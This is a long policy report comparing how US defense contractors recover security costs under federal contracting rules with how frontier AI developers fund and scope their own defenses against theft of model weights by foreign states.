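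When the government changes a contract's security requirements, the standard clause makes the contract subject to an equitable adjustment, as if the government had ordered a change in the work itself. If the government reclassifies a project from Secret to Top Secret halfway through a $40 million fixed-price contract, and the contractor has to spend $800,000 on a stronger vault and more guards, it can claim that amount and normally a reasonable profit on it. Under the usual fixed-price terms, the contractor must assert its claim within 30 days of receiving the written order and show that the change caused the expense. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the government already pays the actual costs, so the adjustment mainly raises the estimated cost and perhaps the fee.

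The government can also ask for a lower price if it declassifies the project and the contractor no longer needs the vault's night guards.

Revisions to Part 117 are a harder case because they apply to every cleared contractor. A contractor could argue that a new rule requiring better alarms changes the security requirements under its contract. The government could reply that the contractor agreed in advance to follow revisions and should have allowed for them in its price. The clause supports both arguments, so a contractor facing an expensive revision should get an answer from its contracting officer before spending the money.

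The more serious limit is that a new danger does not by itself trigger an adjustment. If a foreign intelligence service starts recruiting machinists at submarine suppliers and the government responds by ordering stricter checks, a supplier can ask for a higher price. A supplier that notices first and adds the checks itself has no claim under the clause. It may recover some of the cost through its indirect rates, but it bears the cost on existing fixed-price work.

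Clause 52.204-2 may soon appear in new contracts under a different number. In June, OMB (2026) described the first of three packages of rules that will make the overhaul permanent. That package expanded Part 40, which covers security, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Older contracts will keep the old number unless the parties amend them.

### "Security is an allowable cost"

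In 2019 Katie Arrington, a Pentagon official working on a cybersecurity certification program, tried to reassure contractors by telling them that "security is an allowable cost." The consulting firm Redstone GCI quoted her in a blog post, *DFARS Cybersecurity Costs are Allowable So What*, and asked why anyone would have thought otherwise. Nothing in Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation had ever prohibited these costs. It mattered more to contractors whether they could charge the costs to a single contract and recover them in full. Redstone GCI thought most could not, because the spending benefits several contracts and so belongs in the indirect rates.

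Arrington was right about the rule, and it is valuable to firms that do mostly cost-reimbursement work. It is much less valuable to other firms, because "allowable" means only that a contractor may include a cost in its charges where the cost rules apply. The customer may still refuse to pay more, or the contractor may have no contract to charge.

#### Fixed-price and commercial contracts

Security costs can affect a fixed price during negotiation. Szeliga and Alvarado note that the government often examines a bidder's separate costs when it negotiates fixed-price contracts, and Part 31 then applies to those costs. A contractor that expects to spend 5% on security can include that in its estimate. But according to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, under both the old and new versions of Part 31 the final price reflects agreement only on the total, not on each item. The contractor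 may believe the price includes $2 million for security while the government's negotiator believes it includes $1 million, and the contract has no line that settles the difference.

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps whatever it saves and pays for any overrun. This encourages efficiency, but it also gives the contractor a reason to cut security to the minimum that inspectors will accept. A contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract loses little by hiring an unnecessary guard, so auditors have to do more to control waste. Some contracts fall in between. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, for example, the government and the contractor share overruns and savings by an agreed formula, up to a ceiling price.

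Security costs are harder still to recover on commercial products. When the government buys something that a company also sells to the public, such as ordinary software, it usually pays a fixed price based on the market. It has little reason to examine the seller's costs, so Part 31 seldom applies. The seller can raise its price to pay for better protection against spies, but its customers can then buy from a rival that spends less. If the product contains nothing classified, the government might not require the protection.

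#### Spending before a contract

A firm that wants its first classified contract may have to prepare a secure site before it earns anything. Part 31 allows some costs from before a contract takes effect, but only if the firm incurred them because of the negotiations, in anticipation of the award, and had to in order to meet the proposed delivery schedule. A company that secures its site two years early, hoping to attract military customers, will not meet those conditions.

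A company that invests in security before its first government contract may recover part of the investment later. Suppose it builds a secure workshop for $4 million and expects the building to last 20 years, so depreciation is $200,000 a year. If the contract begins two years after the workshop opens, the company can start to charge a share of the yearly depreciation from then on. But it has normally lost the $400,000 of depreciation from the first two years, along with the wages of anyone who guarded the workshop during that time.

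An established contractor can spread indirect costs over its existing government contracts, so it may be able to recover some of the cost of guards and depreciation as it incurs them. The rules therefore give it a large advantage over a newcomer that spends the same amount on the same protection. Requiring a sponsor keeps newcomers from spending money on clearances they will never use, but it doesn't help them finance the clearances they need.

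#### Subcontractors

Small suppliers do much of the secret work on a weapon. The main contractor must check that a supplier has the right clearance before sharing classified information with it. Suppliers therefore take on the duty to protect that information, but they do not always have a right to reimbursement for the cost.

If every company in the supply chain has a cost-reimbursement contract, a supplier can charge its allowable security costs to the company above it, and those costs are passed up to the government. This stops at the first firm-fixed-price subcontract. The main contractor can charge the government the price it paid, as long as it negotiated that price properly, but the supplier gets only that price. If guards cost the supplier more than it expected, it usually can't claim the difference from the government, because its contract is with the main contractor.

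Clause 52.204-2 gives suppliers less certainty too. The main contractor must put similar terms into classified subcontracts, but without the reference to the government's procedure for changes. Whether a supplier gets more money after a new security requirement therefore depends on its subcontract. A large contractor can negotiate good terms with the government more easily than a 30-person machine shop can with the large contractor.

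Small firms also have less work to spread the cost over. A security officer and an alarmed room might cost $300,000 a year at a firm with $3 million of other costs, a rate of 10%. The contractor with the $10 million pool has a rate of 5%, though it spends more than 30 times as much. Both rates may be reasonable, but a buyer comparing prices will notice the difference.

#### Lost bids

A company that bids and loses can recover some of its expenses only if it has other government contracts. Part 31 lets it charge the cost of preparing bids, including unsuccessful ones, to those contracts as an indirect cost.

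That rule covers the work of writing and supporting a bid, not a secure building put up in the hope of winning. A completely unused building is an idle facility, and its costs are generally unallowable. They can be allowed if the company needs the space for swings in its workload, or if it needed the building when it acquired it and could not have foreseen the later change. In the second case, the company can usually charge the costs for no more than a year. Losing a competition is foreseeable, so a firm that builds for a single bid can't count on the second exception.

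Spending more on security can also cause a company to lose a contract. Suppose two companies each expect $100 million of direct costs. One spends 5% on security and bids $105 million, while the other spends 3% and bids $103 million. If both meet the government's minimum requirements and everything else is equal, a buyer choosing on price will pick the second. The first company's extra $2 million was an allowable cost, but the company has no contract to charge it to. Redstone GCI had hoped that evaluators would reward bidders whose rates were higher because they complied fully with the rules, but it had not seen any do so. Evaluators mostly treated compliance as a yes-or-no question and didn't seriously test how well a company was doing. Under that approach, a company can safely spend enough to pass, but spending more makes its next bid harder to win.

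## What contractor security costs, what the government supplies free, and how well it works

Letting contractors charge the government for security helps the country only if they buy enough of it and it keeps foreign states out. There are few good public figures on either point. The totals for spending on protecting classified information are old and come from a rough survey, and the evidence on results is mostly audits, legal settlements and the few thefts that became public. The Defense Department has published more detailed estimates for a newer program covering unclassified data, but they leave out much of what a firm must spend.

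### What companies spend on classified information

Cost figures usually come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the classification system. ISOO reported that protecting classified information cost industry $1.49 billion in fiscal 2017, almost 17% more than the year before. The government itself spent $18.39 billion, including $6.59 billion for classified computer systems and $2.63 billion for physical security. Industry's total was about 8% of the government's. Companies presumably recovered much of their cost from taxpayers through government contracts, but ISOO did not estimate how much.

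The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection* describes the two-question survey behind the industry figure. The security officer at each site reports what the site spends on security staff and estimates what share of its total security costs that represents. If the officer reports $300,000 and estimates that this is 75% of the total, the site's total is calculated as $400,000. The department surveyed all 513 of the larger sites that store classified material and about a third of the 3,375 smallest. About 70% of the sites gave usable answers. Officials filled the gaps with figures from similar sites, dropped extreme values and scaled up the averages.

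ISOO used the top of the statistical range instead of the middle, which raises the total. But the survey covered only sites approved to store classified material, which lowers the total by leaving out companies whose employees have clearances and do their classified work at a military base. The published total averages roughly $380,000 per surveyed site. Individual sites differ widely from that average, since the largest are major weapons plants and the smallest may have one locked room.

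Older figures give more reason for caution. ISOO's *1997 Annual Report* shows industry's cost estimate falling by 73% in a single year, which is unlikely to reflect real cuts in security of that size. The government's figures are no more reliable. In FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018), ISOO's director admitted he didn't know whether the CIA included its gate guards in its figures.

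The 2017 estimate also seems to be the latest available for industry. ISOO suspended its collection of classification statistics in September 2018, according to a list of its documents in FAS's *Information Security Oversight Office*. ISOO's next annual report left out security costs, as Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out. In 2020 the Department of Defense planned to keep surveying about 1,150 company sites a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, but the cost sections of ISOO's reports for 2023 and 2024 contain no industry total.

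Those reports do explain why ISOO distrusts the numbers it still collects. Agencies said they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022 and $300 million in 2023. ISOO (2024) thought they were probably counting differently each year and called the process "useless". The figure then rose to $983 million, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Any figure for what contractors spend on classified security today is a guess based on a nine-year-old survey.

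### The duty to protect unclassified defense data

Much of what a foreign state would want from a defense contractor is not classified. The government calls the more sensitive part controlled unclassified information, which includes many technical drawings, test results and repair manuals. A few thousand drawings can together show how an aircraft works, even if each one reveals little.

Contractors' main duty to protect this data comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, usually known as DFARS 7012. A contractor with this clause must secure its computers that hold the data. If hackers get in, it must tell the Defense Department within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for investigators for at least 90 days. It must also put the clause into any subcontract that involves the data, so the duty also applies to small machine shops that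 have never dealt with the Pentagon directly.

Most contractors must meet the 110 computer security requirements in Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, a firm must require a second proof of identity besides a password, limit employees to the data they need, and keep logs that would reveal an intruder. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. The requirements are mostly good ordinary practice and should keep out many criminals and make a state's attacks harder. But they probably fall well short of RAND's SL4, the level at which a defender can expect to stop most standard operations by state hackers.

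For years the department largely took contractors' word that they had done all this. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which Congress has since chosen as a basis for AI security requirements, is meant to verify their claims. Once the department applies CMMC to a contract, officials may not award the contract to a firm without a passing assessment, or extend it if the firm's assessment is no longer current (Federal Register, 2024).

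The table lists the main requirements for CMMC's three levels and the department's cost estimates from the December 2023 proposed rule, several of which DefenseScoop reported. The Level 2 figures cover a three-year cycle.

| Level | What the firm must have in place | Who checks | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic measures for routine contract information | The firm, every year | Nearly $6,000 | About $4,000 |
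| 2, self-assessed | The 110 NIST requirements | The firm, every three years | Over $37,000 | Nearly $49,000 |
| 2, certified | The same 110 | An outside assessor, every three years | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 tougher ones aimed at advanced hackers, including states | The Defense Department, every three years | About $2.7 million to set up, plus $490,000 in recurring costs | About $21 million to set up, plus $4.1 million in recurring costs |

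### Which costs the department counts

The jump in cost between Level 2 and Level 3 is misleading. The Level 3 figures include the cost of putting the extra protections in place, because those protections are new. The Level 1 and Level 2 figures include only the cost of preparing for the assessment, going through it and reporting the result. The department reasoned that earlier contract clauses already required the protections at those levels, so CMMC did not cause that expense.

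This correctly describes what the new rule adds, but it is a poor guide to what a small firm will spend. *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, a consultancy's white paper, puts the cost of preparing for Level 2 at $40,000 to $250,000 or more. Consultants have an interest in high estimates, so this example uses a figure well below the top of that range. A hypothetical 30-person machine shop that needs $150,000 of work on its computers would spend about $255,000 over the first three years, including certification. The department's estimate would include only $105,000 of that.

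The department can fairly answer that a shop that signed contracts containing DFARS 7012 promised to install these protections and may have raised its prices to pay for them. If it never installed them, giving it extra money now would pay twice for the same security and penalize competitors that kept their promise. This answer is weaker for a shop that took fixed-price subcontracts from a much larger company and had little say over the clause or the price.

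The department expected CMMC to cost a total of about $4.0 billion a year, or $4.2 billion with a lower discount rate for future costs, according to GAO. The government would pay only about $10 million of that at first. Contractors would pay the rest and try to recover it through their prices and indirect rates. The expected annual cost, mostly for checking how firms protect unclassified data, is more than two and a half times the 2017 estimate for industry's protection of classified information. The figures come from different years and methods, but the number of companies involved helps explain the gap. A few thousand company sites store classified information, while the department expects CMMC to affect 337,000 prime contractors and subcontractors, according to KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

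The department began putting CMMC into contracts on November 10, 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. It planned to require outside assessments from November 2026 and to extend the program to all the contracts it covers by November 2028. According to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the department expected the program to affect 1,104 small firms in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 by the fourth. Most small suppliers have therefore not yet had to prove that they comply, and it is too early to judge whether certification has made them harder to steal from.

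Small firms objected that the expense could push them out of defense work and that there might be too few assessors. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, sent the department a letter about these concerns (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024). The department itself concluded that the rule would have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small firms. Its main reply was that the gradual rollout would limit the financial impact, according to Friedman's *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (2025). The rollout gives firms time to save money and find an assessor, but it doesn't reduce what they eventually have to pay.

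### Clearances the government pays for

The background investigation is probably the largest service the government gives contractors. When an engineer needs a Secret or Top Secret clearance for a defense contract, the government investigates the engineer and the employer pays nothing. Even a very rich company could not do this itself, because it has no legal right to search FBI and intelligence records for signs that an applicant works for a foreign government.

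The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations, for government employees as well as contractors. It charges the agencies that request them and aims to cover its full costs, though it planned to hold fiscal 2027 prices at the fiscal 2026 level, according to DCSA (2025). OpenOMB's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Working Capital* shows that the agency expected to collect about $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026. That total does not separate contractors from everyone else, so it can't be used to reliably estimate the subsidy to industry.

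DCSA spends far less on inspecting companies than on vetting people. k4i's *DCSA Industrial Security Spending Surged to $163 Million in FY2025*, a summary of a GAO report, compares $163 million for industrial security with $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year for vetting. Much of the recent increase in industrial security spending went into a replacement computer system and headquarters jobs. Regional field staff grew only from 319 to 329 between 2021 and 2025. Yet DCSA oversees how contractors protect classified material on an estimated 90% to 95% of US classified contracts, according to GAO.

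The government doesn't charge contractors for clearances, but they can lose money waiting for them. Until an engineer is cleared to see the classified drawings, the employer either pays the engineer to do something else or leaves the job empty. An official told an advisory committee in March 2026 that an Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time for access to certain intelligence by 60% to 80%. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) records the official's estimate that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. If that estimate is roughly right, slow approvals cost industry a lot across the whole department. Industry members also complained that officials were taking 12 to 18 months to approve secure facilities.

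The government has also started to help with facilities. A pilot program that Congress created in the 2025 defense authorization act lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's approved systems, so they don't have to build their own. This could help newcomers that don't yet have a contract to charge security costs to, although they will presumably have to rent the space.

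DCSA is also enrolling contractors' employees in an FBI service that sends an alert when the police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file. The first two groups, whose fingerprints the FBI has held since 2010 or later, join at no cost to their employers. DCSA was still looking for ways to reduce or remove the cost for everyone else.

### Free help against hackers

Two government organizations offer defense contractors free computer security. The National Security Agency (NSA) has run a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center since 2020. The NSA says any company with a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information can use it. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs a voluntary program for sharing information about threats. The program admitted only cleared contractors until 2024, when it also opened to uncleared ones that handle sensitive defense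 data.

The NSA and the Cyber Crime Center both offer some things that a company could buy and some that it could not. An NSA leaflet (2024) advertises automated penetration testing, which private firms also sell, and non-public intelligence on threats to the defense industry. The Cyber Crime Center says that up to 95% of its threat data is unavailable from commercial sources, according to ExecutiveGov. That figure comes from the program's own recruiting material, and "up to" means the actual share could be much lower.

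The NSA reported that more than 1,000 partners had signed up with its center by May 2024. Even if all of them were defense contractors, they would be about 0.3% of the firms CMMC will affect. The center's reach is wider than that figure suggests, because some partners are large internet and software providers, and a fix in their products can protect millions of other users. Still, the great majority of defense suppliers were getting no direct help. The Cyber Crime Center may also have had trouble keeping up with demand, because it had paused admitting new contractors, though it was recruiting again in 2026.

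An NSA official quoted by ClearanceJobs called the work "entirely voluntary" for contractors and took particular satisfaction in helping small companies that can't afford decent security. Those companies are also the least likely to have an employee whose job includes finding such programs and acting on the warnings. The NSA's test may show that intruders could reach a machine shop's drawings through an old server, but the shop must pay to replace it.

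Public budget figures for the two programs are hard to find, so taxpayer spending per firm can't be estimated reliably. The free services also cover only a small part of a contractor's duties. The NSA's leaflet links its testing to two of the 110 NIST requirements and its threat intelligence to one. A contractor can use every free service and still be far from passing a CMMC assessment.

### Audits, scores and settlements

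The record of inspections is poor. The agency that preceded DCSA was unable to review about 60% of cleared sites in fiscal 2016, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information*. Those sites belonged to companies that held or could hold secrets, and they were under the stricter of the two systems. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined contractors required to follow the NIST standard for unclassified data and found that, more than a year after the deadline, they had not consistently used strong passwords or a second proof of identity.

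Since late 2020, most contractors covered by the NIST standard have also had to give the department a score for their compliance. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how important the requirement is. The lowest possible score is −203. The department doesn't publish firms' scores, but a 2022 survey of 300 contractors found that 87% scored below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to contractors, but the result is consistent with what the inspector general found.

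Contractors scored their own security, and some of the scores were wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case.

The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can also file such cases and keep a share of the money. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had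 used a noncompliant computer system for work on 29 defense contracts. Those two settlements involved no admission of liability.

These cases are evidence that a contractor's signed promise doesn't guarantee a secure network. They don't show how common the problem is, because a case usually begins when an insider comes forward. The government also didn't have to prove that a foreign state had stolen anything. The settlements are small for a company of Raytheon's size, but one might cost a small contractor far more than the security it skipped.

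### What foreign states have taken

Foreign organizations try to get classified information and technology from US industry thousands of times a year, according to GAO. Most attempts probably fail, and companies do not always notice the ones that succeed. Lohn's testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), dates Chinese attacks on defense contractors back more than twenty years, to a campaign investigators named Titan Rain.

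One of the best-documented thefts involved Boeing. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who worked in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China from 2008 to 2014 to steal data on American military aircraft. Su told them which people and files to target, and translated some of what they stole. The hackers boasted in their reports of taking 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 military transport plane. Boeing was one of the world's largest defense contractors, with a professional security staff and many government contracts over which to spread the cost of security.

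A later theft showed the weakness of the rules for unclassified data. In January and February 2018, weeks after the deadline for meeting the NIST standard, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a company working for a navy submarine research center in Rhode Island. The *Washington Post* reported in June that they had taken 614 gigabytes of material, including details of Sea Dragon, a secret project to put a new anti-ship missile on submarines. The data was highly sensitive when put together, but the contractor had kept it on an unclassified network.

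Lohn told the commission that most major intrusions had exploited basic lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing multifactor authentication. If so, compliance with DFARS 7012 would have prevented or at least slowed many of them, and checking contractors' compliance sooner would have helped the country a lot. But the thefts that investigators can reconstruct are probably the clumsier ones, since a state's best operations may leave no trace. Known cases therefore make basic measures look more sufficient than they are.

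### Whether reimbursement bought better protection

The public evidence cannot show whether firms that could recover their security costs were better protected than those that could not. The known cases are mixed. Boeing could recover much of its spending and still lost the C-17 files. Small suppliers on fixed-price subcontracts have the weakest claim to repayment, and all the signs suggest many of them have poor security, but they also have fewer specialists and less equipment to begin with.

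Counting breaches would not settle the question. Large contractors hold more of what foreign states want, so they attract more attacks, and they are also more likely to notice and report intrusions. A company with poor security may report no breaches because it has never looked for them. A fair comparison would have to match firms of similar size and importance that differ mainly in how much of their work is under cost-reimbursement contracts.

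The Defense Department could attempt this because it holds contractors' assessment scores, and its auditors know which firms can pass their security costs through to the government. The scores will become more trustworthy as CMMC replaces self-grading with outside assessments. No published study seems to combine the two sets of records. Until one does, the case for reimbursing contractors rests on the reasonable expectation that firms buy more security when someone else pays for it, though the settlements are a reminder that some will accept a contract without doing the security work it requires.

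## Who pays for frontier AI security now

Frontier AI developers pay for their own security, as reactor owners do. Unlike reactor owners, they largely decide how strong an attacker to defend against. They publish these decisions in voluntary safety policies, in which they promise a reasonable defense against criminals and much less against foreign states.

### What the developers promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 lists several dangerous abilities that an AI model might have. For each one, it gives the company's own plan and the protections Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have. On security, its recommendations for the industry go well beyond its own plan.

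The plan starts from ASL-3, Anthropic's name for its current protections. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. A more capable model might replace the few specialists who can design a new weapon, or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends security for such models roughly in line with SL4, the first of RAND's levels aimed at state attackers. But it says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its recommendations.

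For models that speed up research, Anthropic plans to log nearly everything that happens in its internal AI development and to search the logs for spies and other threats. It also plans "moonshot" research into defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers, and had started work on two such projects by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). In May, Anthropic (2026) listed target dates of September 15 and 30 for this work. The company removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't easily judge how much closer the projects could bring the company to SL4.

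Anthropic justifies the gap between its plan and its recommendation as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build better defenses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against improving security, because better security protects a developer's own model whatever its rivals do. That protection achieves little if a thief can take an equally good model from another company, but a state that wants the best model has to steal it from whoever has it.

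The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That condition is hard to meet in an industry with several close rivals. Under the policy, the recommended security also depends on international cooperation. Developers and states that join a credible international safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so a treaty could reduce the security each one needs.

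In November 2026 Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic thinks a frontier developer at this threshold should have about SL4 security, but its policy does not oblige it to reach that level.

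OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". A model with High abilities needs security controls that include tight access limits, monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models with Critical abilities, and it promised to halt further development of such models until it had one. That promise could become expensive. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

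Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, it noted that some protections do much less good if other developers don't adopt them.

| Developer and policy | Security for models with serious weapons-related abilities | Security for the most capable models |
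|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises to keep or improve ASL-3 | Recommends about SL4 for the whole industry; promises research and monitoring itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requires a list of controls | Promises to halt development until it has written a standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends SL2 | Recommends SL4 once models can automate AI research |

All three companies expected to need stronger security for more capable models. None of their policies contains a plain promise to keep out a foreign intelligence service today.

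### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 edition) lists the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad techniques against many targets at once. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

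That edition also excluded every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state had recruited them. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new edition took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It was worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal the weights. Few employees were in a position to steal them. The reasoning is sound for the risk of amateurs getting weapons, since a state able to steal the weights already has its own biologists. But it doesn't cover what a state would gain from using a leading AI model for its own research, hacking or military planning.

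Anthropic returned to the subject in a risk report published on August 14, 2026. The report describes the company as it was on July 15, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out. According to Faisal, Anthropic placed two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards:

- sophisticated insiders;
- nation-state attackers who use novel zero-day attack chains.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An attack chain combines several weaknesses, for example one to get into an employee's laptop and another to move from there to the servers that hold the weights. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover everything a state might do. Anthropic still means to stop a Chinese government hacker who logs in with a stolen password. Most of the known thefts from defense contractors exploited basic lapses of that kind.

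Anthropic also wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either, and that it was investing heavily to do so. Some of the weaknesses are ordinary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters.

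These exclusions closely resemble the enemy-of-the-state rule but have a different legal standing. A regulator made that rule, and an opponent could challenge it in court. Anthropic set these exclusions itself, in what it calls a voluntary framework. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changing them, and its board can approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent its public mission.

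A boundary that Anthropic sets in its own policy gives it little legal protection. A reactor owner can cite section 50.13 when somebody demands defenses against an air raid. If a stolen model caused a disaster, Anthropic could not rely on its policy in the same way, and the victims' lawyers might use the policy as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Anthropic can, however, tighten the policy without waiting for a regulator.

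The exclusions are closer in substance to the design basis threat, because they depend partly on the attacker's methods. But the NRC sets that threat for reactor owners and tests their defenses with mock attacks, while Anthropic decides for itself which threats to defend against and largely evaluates its own defenses. Its policy does provide for outside experts to review some of its risk reports.

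The AEC and Anthropic also had different reasons for their exclusions. The AEC left enemy states to the armed forces, while Anthropic thought that theft by the attackers it excluded would add little to the dangers ASL-3 covers. But neither exclusion makes anyone else responsible for stopping the excluded attackers.

### The security ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Faisal's summary attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Later accounts, such as *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet, repeat the newspaper's findings and so add no independent support.

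One source, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3 and that this was well below what they need against China. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published earlier in the year by the newsletter attacksurfaceai, had similarly judged frontier developers' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3. It also noted that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology.

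Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the assessments' precision. An outside team can't see how well a company separates its networks or monitors its staff, so it may rate the defenses too low. It may also miss a weakness that only an internal inspection would find.

The objection matters little for defense against states, because even a company that fully met SL3 would have no assurance against a targeted operation by an intelligence agency. Anthropic agrees with its critics on this in its August report. The names of the standards may also mislead. A company could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because SL3 covers insiders and ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones.

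The models at risk include some that the public cannot use. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and other internal work, and said it had no current plans to release it. Keeping such a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but a foreign state could still steal it. In December 2026 the NSA also warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to some encryption systems. A foreign government that tries to read encrypted messages would badly want the details of those discoveries.

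Successes like these raise the cost of defense, because each one gives the most capable states another reason to make an AI developer a top-priority target.

### What it would take to resist a state

Rosen said the necessary measures include isolating developers' systems from outside networks, controlling their supply chains more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She acknowledged that these measures could slow developers' work on new models.

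In 2024, RAND recommended limiting outgoing data to prepare for the strongest attackers. Such a limit would slow the theft of a model's weights. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in less than three minutes over an ordinary data-center connection of 100 gigabits per second. Over a connection physically limited to one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders a chance to notice.

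The slow connection could still send customers about 250,000 tokens of text per second. A large developer would need many such connections, and each would give a patient thief another way to take data out. Researchers would have more trouble than customers because they routinely move huge files between data centers and want to examine a model directly instead of sending it questions over a slow connection.

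Guards and equipment may therefore be the smaller part of the bill. If a hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on research and isolation makes that research 10% less productive, the company loses the equivalent of $1 billion a year, on top of what it spends on guards and equipment. That loss would not appear in its security budget, and a government that reimbursed only guards and equipment would leave the company to bear it.

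Developers can buy some of what they need without government help, including better locks, isolated buildings, stricter monitoring and hired hackers to test the defenses. Staff vetting is harder because companies have no access to intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough.

Supply chains raise a similar problem. A developer can inspect the chips it buys, but perhaps only an intelligence agency knows which supplier to distrust. Rosen thought AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized government expertise. Taxpayers would pay for this in-kind support unless the government charged a fee.

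### Where the money comes from

Developers now buy some of this expertise by hiring people who have it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI companies were recruiting from the intelligence agencies and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. The head of Strider, a firm that sells companies intelligence about state espionage, said that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits when companies believe this, but the developers' hiring suggests that they do believe it.

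The developers pay these salaries, but taxpayers paid for much of the training. A former CIA officer knows how foreign intelligence services recruit people and can teach a company to spot the attempts. But the officer cannot bring the agency's files or legal powers, and the officer's knowledge of current operations goes out of date.

Frontier AI developers pay for security with money from customers and investors. OpenAI spent more than it earned in 2025, so its investors in effect covered part of its spending on security, computers and researchers. Investors may tolerate such losses while they expect large profits later.

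Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the developers' spending on cybersecurity didn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She thought they could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". One would expect firms to spend too little when they bear only part of the harm from a theft. Her remedy would leave the companies paying, whereas Rosen's would bring in public help. A government could do both by ordering a company to vet its staff and running the checks itself.

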